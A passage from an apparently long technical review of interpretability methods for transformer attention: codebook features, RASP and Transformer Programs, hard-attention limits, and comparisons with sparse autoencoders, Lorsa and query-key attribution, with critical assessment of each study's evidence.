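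Other researchers have since used codebooks to find concepts in the activations of models that were already trained. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) does this for large language models. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports that the word "entertainment" was assigned to one code in a negative film review and to another in a positive one. Of the words assigned to the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those assigned to the second came from positive ones. Such codes can be informative even if they don't preserve everything the model needs to make its predictions.

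### What the codes respond to

Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, years in the 2000s, names beginning with B and units of area in the Wikipedia model, and codes for fire, fighting and negative emotions in the children's stories model. They describe each code by looking at the tokens that activate it. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) notes that their evidence for interpretability is mainly qualitative.

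The researchers made one quantitative comparison on natural text. For codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, they wrote a text-matching rule, such as one that finds four-digit numbers beginning with 2, and compared how well each code and the best neuron detected the matches. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher. But the researchers chose codes that looked interpretable and wrote the rules to fit them. They acknowledge that this favours the codes, but consider the bias partly offset by their search through all the neurons for the best competitor. They give the number of neurons as 410 million, but that is the number of parameters, and the model has far fewer neurons.

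A code can also be hard to interpret because it may activate on a word other than the one that expresses its meaning. In the children's stories model, a code for fighting may activate on "the" rather than the adjacent word "quarrel". In the researchers' examples, it activates on "quarrel loudly" in one sentence but on "the" in another, where two characters are fighting over some thread. The researchers suspect that the model stores information at nearby positions and retrieves it later through attention. Meister and colleagues raised the same difficulty for attention weights. Discrete codes do not solve this problem, so anyone who labels a code from the tokens that activate it also has to read the surrounding text.

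Many codes have no label. Some in the state-machine model followed no pattern the researchers could find. Most codes in the one-layer language model made sense to them, but in a post for the Stanford AI Lab they write that many in the larger model "appear uninterpretable at a glance". They leave open whether more effort would explain these codes. They suggest trying larger codebooks and checking whether some codes regularly occur together and jointly represent one feature.

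The evidence therefore only partly supports the premise that a rarely active part comes to mean one thing. Codes are also used very unevenly. In a one-layer model with $k = 1$, a few codes were active extremely often and most hardly ever, much as a few words make up most of a text. A reader can check a rare code against all its occurrences, but the most frequently active codes have the most varied occurrences to explain.

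### Steering a model towards a topic

As a causal test in language, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that set the topic of a text. They picked codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, then kept those that also appeared in other passages on the same topic. While the model generated text, they switched these codes on at every token. In the milder version, a topic code replaced the least similar of a head's 8 selected codes. In the stronger one, 8 copies of the topic code replaced all of them, erasing everything else that the head would have passed on. The percentages show how many of the Wikipedia model's texts mentioned the topic:

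| Topic | No intervention | One code replaced per topic code | All codes replaced | Heads changed in the stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 4 |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% | 8 |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% | 5 |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% | 11 |

Altering a few of the model's 384 heads changed the topic of most of its texts. In the children's stories model, the milder version of this change brought seven topics, including dragons, flowers and princesses, into 65% to 100% of stories. The topic often appeared only many words later, where it fit the sentence. One continuation of "The war was fought" became a description of a computer game about battles. The conference version, *Codebook Features* (2024), adds that the same method can influence the gender of pronouns.

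These experiments show that topic codes affect the output, but they are weaker evidence that the codes control it precisely. The researchers detected topics with lists of words. Any text containing "game" counted as about video games, and "player" or "league" was enough for football. They also describe the steered stories as often incoherent. A stricter test would switch on unrelated codes in the same heads, to measure how much of the change comes from disturbing the heads at all, and check whether the rest of the text stays as good as before.

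## Attention built from discrete operations

A codebook on an attention head makes the head's output discrete but leaves its softmax weights continuous. Some designs make both the choice of position and the content discrete. In the strictest of these, the trained model converts into a computer program that a person can run line by line.

### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input, and a program can compute a new one in two ways. An elementwise operation works on each position separately, as an MLP does. A select and aggregate pair moves information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares the query at each position with the key at every position and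 marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as equality. Aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions.

The following program counts how often each letter of a text occurs:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
histogram  = selector_width(same_token)
```

The first line makes each position attend to every position with the same letter, and the second counts the marked positions in each row. An attention head can't count directly, because it averages. If the text starts with a special marker, here written §, the head can attend to it as well:

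| Position | § | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| l | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the value is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. At either "l", the head gives three positions a weight of 1/3 each, so its output is 1/3. An MLP can then recover the count by computing $1/(1/3) - 1 = 2$. Without the marker, the program needs a second head. Weiss and colleagues suggest that real models may use separator tokens for counting in this way. If so, a strong edge to the first token isn't always an attention sink for spare weight.

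A RASP program also gives a transformer size sufficient for its task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on seven tasks, and most reached at least 99.5% accuracy. With one layer fewer, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. For sorting, however, a single layer still reached 99.0%, although the program needed two. The one-layer transformer seemed to count how often each letter of its limited alphabet occurred and work out the order from the counts.

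Trained models don't necessarily use the program a person would write. For histograms, the trained head's attention closely matched the table above. For reversal, the second layer matched the hand-written program, but the first computed the sequence length differently. A RASP program therefore shows how a transformer could do a task, but researchers still have to check whether a particular model does it that way.

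*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, which Weiss and colleagues had not done. Researchers can test interpretability methods on the resulting transformers because their mechanisms are known. Writing enough programs by hand is slow, so *TracrBench* (2024) uses language models to write them. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) adapts RASP to models that, like GPT-2, attend only to the current and earlier tokens.

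### Learning the program from data

Writing a RASP program requires knowing how to solve the task. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) therefore trained transformers under constraints that guarantee the models can be translated into code.

They first divided the residual stream into named variables. Each variable has $k$ possible values and its own block of $k$ numbers, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. At the start there are two variables, the token and its position. Each attention head does the following:

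1. It reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. Training chooses which.
2. It looks up the query's value in a learned table, called a predicate, which names one matching key value.
3. It attends to the nearest position where the key has that value, or to the first token if there is none.
4. It copies the value variable from that position into a new block of the stream.

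The scores for all pairs of positions are

$$S = (xW_Q)\, W_{\text{predicate}}\, (xW_K)^\top$$

where each row of the $k \times k$ predicate matrix contains a single 1. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only pick out a block. With $L$ layers of $H$ such heads, the stream ends with $(2 + LH)k$ numbers. Since no two heads write to the same block, the stream has no superposition, and a reader can always trace a value back to the head that wrote it.

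In one small task, the model reads alternating letters and digits, such as a1b2b2a, and has to output the digit that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier. In the trained program, the first head attends to the previous position and copies its token, so the position of "1" records "a". The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At the final "a", it finds the position that records "a" and copies the "1". The program implements this induction head as two short Python functions and was correct on every test example.

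Training has to search a large number of discrete options. With two variables and eight values, a single head has $2^3 \times 8^8$ possible settings, or about 134 million. With 16 values, it has about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$. Friedman and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax trick for the choice of variables, the rows of the predicate and the attended position, lowering the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training. After training, they took the most likely option for each choice and converted the result to Python.

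They also allowed two other kinds of component. A counting head sums numbers over all matching positions. An MLP reads two variables and outputs one, so a table listing the output for each possible input describes it completely. With 16 values per variable, that table has 256 rows.

### Accurate on short inputs

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used. Inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks, in which the model says at each position whether the brackets so far are balanced, could still become balanced, or are invalid. The last column counts lines of Python after automatic removal of redundant code:

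| Task | Accuracy | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence | 99.79% | 713 |
| Count each token | 100% | 160 |
| Count the tokens that share a frequency | 98.40% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 666 |
| One kind of bracket | 99.30% | 892 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 99.09% | 733 |

Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks, but not on the two counting tasks, where the counting heads give the programs an advantage. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but the programs got much worse. In the hardest setting, the programs were over 50 percentage points behind.

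The constrained model's poor accuracy at reversing sequences seems to come mainly from training. The model can express a known program that reverses sequences of any length using two layers with one attention head each. But a model of that size, trained from random settings on sequences of up to 16 tokens, reached only about 24% accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention components and the MLP's choice of inputs to the known solution and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third.

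The researchers next left one component random at a time. Accuracy stayed around 95% when the MLP's inputs were random. It fell to between 14% and 44% when the random component was the first head's variables, the second head's variables or the second head's predicate. They write that a single random attention component is enough to make training fail, but the three runs with a random predicate in the first head still reached 78% to 99%. Their broader conclusion, that the hard part is choosing what to read and where, still holds.

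On real text the programs look more competitive. In named entity recognition, where the model labels words as people, places, organisations and so on, the program scored 76.1 on F1, a combined measure of missed and false labels out of 100. A standard transformer scored 70.5. That transformer was a weak opponent, though, since giving each word its most common label already scores 66.2. The researchers also tried four text classification tasks:

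| Task | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Topic of news text | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

On three of the four classification tasks, a classifier that ignores word order comes within about two points of both transformers. These tasks barely need attention, so the results are little evidence of whether a discrete program can replace it. The fourth task, classifying question types, does need attention, and there the program scored three points below the standard transformer. None of the experiments involved language modelling on ordinary text.

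### Exact code that is still hard to read

The Python program computes the same function as the discrete model, so it is a completely faithful explanation of the model. A researcher can set a breakpoint, step through an example and see which head produced an error. Codebook features and sparse attention don't allow this, because both leave parts of the model continuous.

A learned program can still be hard to understand. A person can reverse a sequence in two lines of RASP, but the learned program takes 713 lines of Python, including basic library functions. Friedman and colleagues looked closely at a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines. One of its heads attends to a 1 at early positions and to a 4 at later ones. Finding a 1 makes an output of 1 more likely near the start, and finding a 4 makes an output of 4 more likely further on. This is a reasonable heuristic for short random sequences,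 but it isn't a sorting algorithm. Each head is easy to explain, but the program's accuracy comes from combining many such heuristics.

The 300 lines of code also leave out the continuous weights of the linear classifier that turns the final variables into an answer. When the outputs of two heads point to different answers, a reader has to add up those weights to find out which answer the model gives.

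For natural language, a reader also has to interpret the variables. The entity program represents each word by four variables, each with 32 possible values. One value of one variable covers Australia, France, Spain and England, which makes sense as a group, but another covers "during", "leader", "quoted", "manager" and "came". As with codebooks, a discrete value is easy to list but may not have a single meaning.

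Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and they asked no independent readers to explain or predict what a program does. They made some choices to keep the code short. In preliminary experiments, models that let a query value match several key values performed about as well but were harder to understand. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues this work with another architecture, the Discrete Transformer, and aims to extract verifiable programs from it.

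### What hard attention cannot compute

Better training would not remove every limit of hard attention. As Weiss and colleagues report, Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise correctly nested strings with two kinds of bracket. Such a transformer cannot reliably accept strings like "([])" and reject strings like "([)]" at every length and depth.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) found that one type of hard-attention transformer recognises exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings that one can define from single letters using concatenation, union and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. In this type of transformer, each head reads a single position, a mask restricts it to positions on one side of the current one, and the model receives no position numbers.

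The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, despite the repetition. A model only has to check that the string begins with "a", ends with "b" and never has the same letter twice in a row, and a head that reads the previous letter can check for repeated letters. The language of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's is not star-free. Recognising it requires tracking whether the number of a's so far is odd or even, and a fixed number of single-position lookups can't do that for strings of every length.

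These results concern strings of unlimited length, so they don't contradict the 99.09% that a Transformer Program scored with two kinds of bracket. Any finite set of strings is star-free, including the set of valid bracket strings of up to 16 tokens. But a program that works up to 16 tokens may rely on rules that fail on longer strings. RASP is less restricted, since its aggregate operation can average over many positions. With one additional operation, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs that handle any number of bracket types with a fixed number of heads and layers.

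Weiss and colleagues also conclude that restricting attention to a fixed sparse pattern of about $n \log n$ pairs loses expressive power. They reason that a transformer with full attention can sort, and sorting $n$ arbitrary items takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons. Strictly, this argument applies only to patterns in which the number of pairs grows more slowly than $n \log n$. It also doesn't apply to gates like those of Draye and colleagues, which compare every query with every key before most of the gates close.

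### What soft attention adds

Hard matching also discards partial evidence. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) studies transformers that predict sequences in which each token depends on the previous $k$. A strict induction head would find earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens and count what came next. For larger $k$, exact matches are rare, and a model that relies on them gives every unseen continuation a probability of zero.

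Trained transformers, including standard ones, also used partial matches. In the mechanism that D'Angelo and colleagues describe, the attention weight on an earlier position is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i \in M} \beta_i\Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of context positions that match and $\beta_i$ is the learned importance of each. With $k = 3$ and every $\beta_i = 2$, a full match counts 403 times as much as no match, a match on two tokens 55 times and a match on one token 7 times. If the full context has occurred before, it dominates. If it hasn't, the model falls back on shorter or incomplete matches. Hard matching is the limit of this rule as $\beta_i$ grows.

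D'Angelo and colleagues borrowed the separated residual stream from Friedman and colleagues but kept softmax. They cite a proof that attention-only transformers with such a stream are equivalent to ordinary ones. Keeping each head's output in its own block therefore does not reduce expressive power. The losses in Transformer Programs must come from the hard choices and from the limits on what each component can read and compute.

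### Sharpening attention after training

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) kept softmax during training and then tested whether their model could work with nearly hard attention. They trained a 29-million-parameter language model on grade-school teaching materials. They split its residual stream into two parts: a token stream, which attention updates, and a context stream, which the MLPs update. The model adds the two together for computations that use both. They also limited how heads can mix their outputs. In their recommended setting, each head can only add scaled copies of other heads' vectors to its own, so a 6 × 6 table of numbers describes the mixing among six heads.

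In one version, the token stream stays fixed at the original word vectors, and heads take their values only from it. This addresses Meister and colleagues' main objection to reading attention as a list of words. When a head attends to "good", the value it reads contains only "good", with nothing mixed in from "not". The queries and keys still use the full stream, so context influences which words the head attends to.

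The recommended mixing raised the loss by 2.5%, and fully separate heads and MLP channels raised it by 7.9%. Both increases are relative to a baseline that already had two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss by about another 3%, so the 2.5% understates the total increase over an ordinary transformer.

Kerce and Fox sharpened attention by multiplying every score by up to 16 before softmax, without retraining. For the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, multiplying by 16 changes the weights from 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18 to 0.96, 0.04 and almost exactly 0.

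| Mixing between heads | Loss, normal scores | Loss, scores × 16 | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.80 | 2.16 | 43% |
| Scaled copies only | 1.84 | 2.14 | 35% |
| None in attention | 1.87 | 2.38 | 67% |

All the models still produced sensible text, which Kerce and Fox take as a sign that the models had learned discrete algorithms. The model with unrestricted mixing did better than the one with separate heads, so separating the heads doesn't explain this robustness. Perplexity also increased substantially.

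Passing the test also doesn't prove that a head selects single tokens. A head that gives every token exactly the same score averages over all of them, and multiplying the scores by 16 leaves them equal. A better check would force each head in turn to attend to only one token and measure how much worse the model performs.

The evidence that the model is easier to interpret comes from the researchers' own automatic measures. They calculated how much the average attention patterns of different heads differ, on a scale where 0 means identical. The value rose from 0.42 with 4 heads to 0.85 with 16, but heads can differ without being understandable, and the comparison did not include an ordinary transformer. A more useful measure was how often a head attends most strongly to the noun that a pronoun refers to. In the version with separate heads, one specialised head did so 48.3% of the time, which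 is still less than half but higher than the 25% to 30% for heads in the unrestricted model. The researchers did not test whether people could explain the model better.

### Values between no and yes

Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, left the attention pattern alone and restricted what heads read. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, passes each head's value through a sigmoid:

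$$v = \sigma(W_v x)$$

Each component of the value, called a channel, now lies between 0 and 1, and a reader can treat it as the degree to which some property holds at that token. Unlike a code in a codebook, it can take intermediate values. In a second design, the head computes two sets of such degrees, $A$ and $B$, and its value contains the products $A \odot B$ and $A \odot (1 - B)$, which represent "A and B" and "A and not B". If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.2, the products are 0.18 and 0.72.

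Oskin first tried to make each head's output readable by forcing it to correspond to words in the vocabulary. The heads learned to promote common words regardless of context, so he restricts only the values and leaves the output matrix free.

Two penalties push each channel's value $v$ towards 0 or 1. The first penalises the size of $v$, which encourages channels to stay off. If values were unbounded, a model could lower this penalty by shrinking every value and enlarging the output matrix to compensate. The second penalises $v(1 - v)$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. A channel that always outputs 0 incurs neither penalty, even though it detects nothing.

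To measure legibility, Oskin ran models with 125 million parameters on about 25,000 tokens of new text and classified each channel by formula. A channel counts as selective if its variance is at least 0.003 and more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. These are the percentages of selective channels:

| Design | Size penalty | Penalty on middle values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
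| Sigmoid, half of heads | 58% | 53% | 57% |
| Sigmoid, all heads | 44% | 46% | 59% |
| Logical, half of heads | 60% | 44% | 38% |
| Logical, three quarters of heads | 62% | 48% | 45% |
| Logical, all heads | 60% | 56% | 54% |

The abstract gives a range of 44% to 62%, which omits one logical design's two-penalty result of 38%. Oskin explains that an "and" is on only when both its inputs are on, so a further push towards zero can turn it off permanently.

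The formula is a loose test of legibility. A channel that outputs 0 on 55% of tokens and 0.15 on the rest would count as selective, although its output never comes near 1. Such channels may be common. With both penalties, 59% of channels in the all-sigmoid model were selective, but only 0.1% of all values were above 0.9, so the average selective channel can exceed 0.9 on at most about 2 tokens in 1,000. The test can also miss good detectors. A channel that outputs 1 on one token in 500 and 0 on the rest has a variance of just under 0.002, so it counts as constant.

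Selective channels do not always have a clear meaning either. Oskin looked at the tokens that most strongly activated each channel in a sample and judged that about half of the channels had a clear meaning. One responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". If the sample is representative, between a fifth and a third of all channels have a meaning he could name. He was the only judge, and he trained each model only once.

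The heads still average these values with softmax weights, so their outputs can be ambiguous. An output of 0.3 could mean that a head put 30% of its weight on tokens that clearly have the property, or that every token has it to a degree of 0.3. Sparse attention would complement the design, because removing most of the attention edges would reduce this ambiguity.

Oskin then combined logical attention with MLPs that use similar operations. In this model, only 30% to 35% of attention channels were selective, as were at most 25% of the MLP inputs he measured. When he traced how the model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", named components accounted for three quarters of the attribution. One MLP unit promoted superlatives and another negations. The superlative unit computed the difference between two detectors of words like "the" and "my", and Oskin says he doesn't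 understand why that works. Knowing which logical operation a unit performs is not enough to explain it. The model may also have memorised the quoted sentence, which is among the most famous in English.

After one pass through the training data, the models performed about as well as an ordinary one, with some exceptions. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the all-sigmoid designs had worse perplexity, at 146 to 210 compared with 109 for the ordinary model. After a second pass, the ordinary model was slightly ahead of the combined one on all the measures Oskin compared. He considers the differences too small to interpret from single runs.

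### Replacing attention with learned concepts

*Prototype Transformer* removes the comparison between pairs of tokens. The model has learned vectors, called prototypes, and each is a channel that gathers information from the text and passes it on, some over short distances and others over long ones. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, as it does with Lingle's quantized keys. There are no attention edges to read, so a person would trace information through the prototypes instead.

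Its developers report that prototypes come to represent concepts people can name, such as "woman", without any training on concept labels, and that editing a prototype changes the model's behaviour in a targeted way. They also report good results on text generation and a standard set of language-understanding tasks. An example like "woman" shows that a prototype can be readable, but judging the whole model would require measuring what share of prototypes independent readers can name and testing how much of the model's behaviour those prototypes explain.

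## Learned codes compared with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A codebook and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) both describe an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. A codebook is part of the model, so later layers receive only the codes. Researchers fit an SAE, by contrast, to a trained model, which keeps using its original activations.

### One activation, two descriptions

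Suppose a layer produces the activation (3, 1), and both methods have learned the same three directions: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The SAE takes the dot product of the activation $a$ with each direction, subtracts a learned threshold (0.5 here) and replaces negative results with zero:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; a \cdot d_i - 0.5), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The dot products are 3, 1 and −2.6, so the coefficients are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The SAE reconstructs the activation as (2.5, 0.5), leaving an error of (0.5, 0.5). A codebook with $k = 2$ instead selects the two codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation. The similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and −0.82, so it selects the first two codes and outputs their sum, (1, 1).

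| Activation | SAE coefficients | SAE reconstruction | SAE error | Codebook output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | (2.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 3) | 0.5, 2.5, 0 | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

The codebook gives the same output for all three activations, although the second is half as long as the first and the third points in a different direction. A real codebook has thousands of codes, with lengths that suit the data, and could separate these cases, but only by selecting different codes, whereas an SAE can change a coefficient.

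The SAE's error leaves the analyst with an incomplete explanation, because the model still computes with (3, 1) and the features account for only part of what later layers receive. In the codebook model, later layers receive (1, 1), and the two codes account for all of it, but the model predicts less well because the codebook discards information. A transcoder's explanation is incomplete in the same way as an SAE's, because it leaves out whatever the transcoder fails to predict about a layer's output.

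| | Codebook | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Together with the model | On a finished model's activations | On a finished model's layer inputs and outputs |
| Active entries | Fixed size | Varying strength | Varying strength |
| Later layers receive | The codes | The original activation | The original layer output |
| Cost of missing information | Worse predictions | Unexplained error | Unexplained error |

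### Features as points or directions

In an appendix to the codebook paper, Tamkin and colleagues attribute the difference to two views of what a feature is. SAEs represent a feature as a direction, along which an activation can extend by any amount, while codebooks represent it as a point, a vector of fixed magnitude that the model either adds or leaves out.

One objection to interpreting each direction as a single feature is that one direction can hold several. If $x$ is the activation along a direction, a later layer can compute $\text{softmax}(x,\; 2x - 1,\; 5x - 7)$. The first entry is the largest when $x$ is below 1, the second when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and the third when $x$ is above 2. An analyst who gave the direction a single label would miss this. The strength of the activation is also ambiguous, because a higher value could mean that the model is more certain of a feature or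 that the feature is more intense.

Another objection to SAEs is that one trained with a penalty on activation size can still pass information through many weak activations, which a codebook prevents. This applies less to SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, though these can still leave information in their reconstruction error.

Tamkin and colleagues concede that a codebook model might use several codes for one feature or one code for several features. They argue that selection by cosine similarity is too simple a rule to allow elaborate combinations. This argument is only partly reassuring, because training can shape the activations to select whichever combinations help prediction. Although each code is either on or off, an active code could still represent more than one state, such as state 12 or state 47.

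The codebooks also slow text generation by 34% to 69%, although a faster search for the best codes recovers some of the speed.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs before the output matrix, where codebook models put their attention codes. They trained one SAE on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, whereas a codebook model has a separate codebook for each head. The SAE can therefore represent a feature that several heads produce together.

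The researchers measured each SAE's accuracy by the share of loss it recovered. If removing a layer's attention output raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, and replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to only 3.1, the SAE recovers 80%. In GPT-2, the SAEs averaged between 3 and 21 active features, depending on the layer, and recovered 76% to 99% of the loss. The researchers judged 80% of the features they sampled interpretable. For one layer of Gemma-2B, a larger model from Google, the SAE averaged 90 active features and recovered 75% of the loss, and they judged 66% of the sampled features interpretable.

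These figures come from 30 features per layer, so an 80% result for one layer has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. They also can't be compared directly with the losses of codebook models, because Kissane and colleagues tested one layer's SAE at a time, while a codebook model runs with all its codebooks at once.

Kissane and colleagues studied what each head does by splitting every feature's direction into one slice per head and comparing the slices' lengths. They then read the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do more than one job. Ablation confirmed this for one head, which helps both to copy digits and to complete web addresses.

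The SAEs also helped to explain indirect object identification, where the prompt introduces two people as "John and Mary" and then repeats one of the names. Earlier researchers had found that the model uses a positional signal to identify the repeated name, but not what the signal was. Three SAE features suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this without the SAE by substituting attention outputs from prompts with different names and extra text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the model's preference for the correct name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

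This is better evidence than a plausible label because it tests a prediction about the original model. However, it explains only what information the heads pass on, not why they attend where they do. The researchers can calculate how much each earlier position contributed to a feature only by treating the attention pattern as fixed.

### Discrete codes from a sparse autoencoder

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, combined the two approaches. They trained an SAE on the outputs of attention heads in an unchanged model, then kept only the number of the strongest feature:

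$$c = \arg\max_j z_j$$

The paper compares its approach with the VQ-VAE, which it describes as equivalent to an SAE with a single active feature that can only take the value 1. The paper's SAE needs no straight-through estimator because the discrete choice comes after training.

The method uses these codes to find the heads involved in a task by comparing positive and negative examples. For indirect object identification, the positive examples repeat one of two names, and the negative examples introduce a third name so that there is no correct answer. A head's score is the fraction of its codes that appear only on the positive examples. If a head has codes 7, 12 and 40 on the positive examples and 7 and 9 on the negative ones, two of its four codes count, so its score is 0.5. Heads with high scores go into the circuit. The SAE was trained on only 10 examples, and the whole procedure typically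 took less than 15 seconds for GPT-2.

On three tasks, this ranking matched hand-found circuits better than three existing methods, although one of those methods found connections better in the docstring task. For indirect object identification, the method selected 40 heads. With the other heads disrupted, the model scored the correct name 3.62 higher than the wrong one, compared with 3.55 for the full model and 4.11 for a hand-found circuit of 26 heads. The selected heads are therefore sufficient for the task, but the circuit is larger than necessary.

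O'Neill and Bui criticise codebook models as unsuitable for explaining existing models because they require changes to the architecture. Their method needs no such changes, but they acknowledge that its codes may not be interpretable. A head could also get a high score only because it detects the third name. The codes show that a head's output differs between the two sets of examples, but not what the head does or why it attends to particular words.

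### Thousands of narrow attention heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, extended the idea of a transcoder to attention. Their method, Lorsa, trains a replacement that predicts an attention layer's output from its input. The replacement has many more heads than the original, but each head reads a single number from every token and writes along a single direction:

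$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, (w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Here $w_v^h$ determines what head $h$ reads, $w_o^h$ is the direction it writes along, and only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute at each position. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 narrow heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active at a time.

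The motivation is attention superposition, the hypothesis that one head can contain parts of several mechanisms and one mechanism can be spread over several heads. About a quarter of the narrow heads that He and colleagues found correspond to more than one original head. For example, one narrow head completes repeated phrases only when the next word is "you", and two heads in the original model contribute almost equally to this behavior. A per-head codebook would need a separate code in each head to describe such a mechanism.

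When Llama is given the arithmetic prompt "36 + 62 =", three narrow heads fetch information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. No single head represents 36, so labelling the heads one at a time would not show how the model identifies the number.

In an automated comparison with SAEs on Pythia's attention outputs, the narrow heads scored higher in 6 cases, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. But most of the narrow heads are inactive, as are most features in attention SAEs. The replacement layer also has eight times as many parameters as the original, and its errors correlate with those of SAEs.

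Lorsa partly explains attention. For the "you" head, a query representing the current word matches a key at a "you" that followed the same word earlier. However, groups of 64 or 128 narrow heads share their query and key matrices, because accuracy fell when He and colleagues made those matrices smaller. Lorsa also learns its own attention patterns, so it could predict the right output by attending to different tokens than the original does.

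### Explaining the attention score itself

*Multitoken transcoders*, which Anthropic researchers described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, give each feature its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns instead of learning new patterns. The weights show which heads carry a feature between positions, but they don't explain the patterns.

To explain an attention pattern, researchers have to look at how queries and keys match. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives an example of how individual SAE features produce an important attention score. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. Draye and colleagues similarly expanded each attention score in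 sparse GPT-2 into contributions from pairs of features.

With an SAE or transcoder, the expansion also contains errors. If $e_q$ and $e_k$ are the parts of the two activations that the features miss, the score before scaling is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \Big(W_Q\big(\textstyle\sum_a f_a + e_q\big)\Big) \cdot \Big(W_K\big(\textstyle\sum_b g_b + e_k\big)\Big)$$

If the features account for 90% of what matters in the query and 90% of what matters in the key, pairs of features account for only about 81% of the attention score. Codebooks on both attention heads and MLPs would remove the unexplained remainder, but none of the larger language models that Tamkin and colleagues compared has both.

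Explaining one score also does not fully explain the attention weight. If only two positions are visible, a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 when the other score is 0, but 0.27 when the other score is 4. To explain a high weight, an analyst also has to explain why other positions scored lower.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) say that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They split the query-key space into small, interpretable groups of directions. Attention scores are high when features in the query and key align within one of these groups.

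| Method | What it explains | Does it explain where a head attends? |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook on a head | What the head passes on | No |
| SAE on attention outputs | What a layer's heads pass on together | No, it takes the pattern as given |
| SAE-derived codes | Which heads a task involves | No |
| Low-rank sparse attention | What narrow replacement heads read and write | Partly, for the replacement |
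| Query-key attribution | Which pairs of features raise or lower a score | Yes, apart from errors and competing positions |

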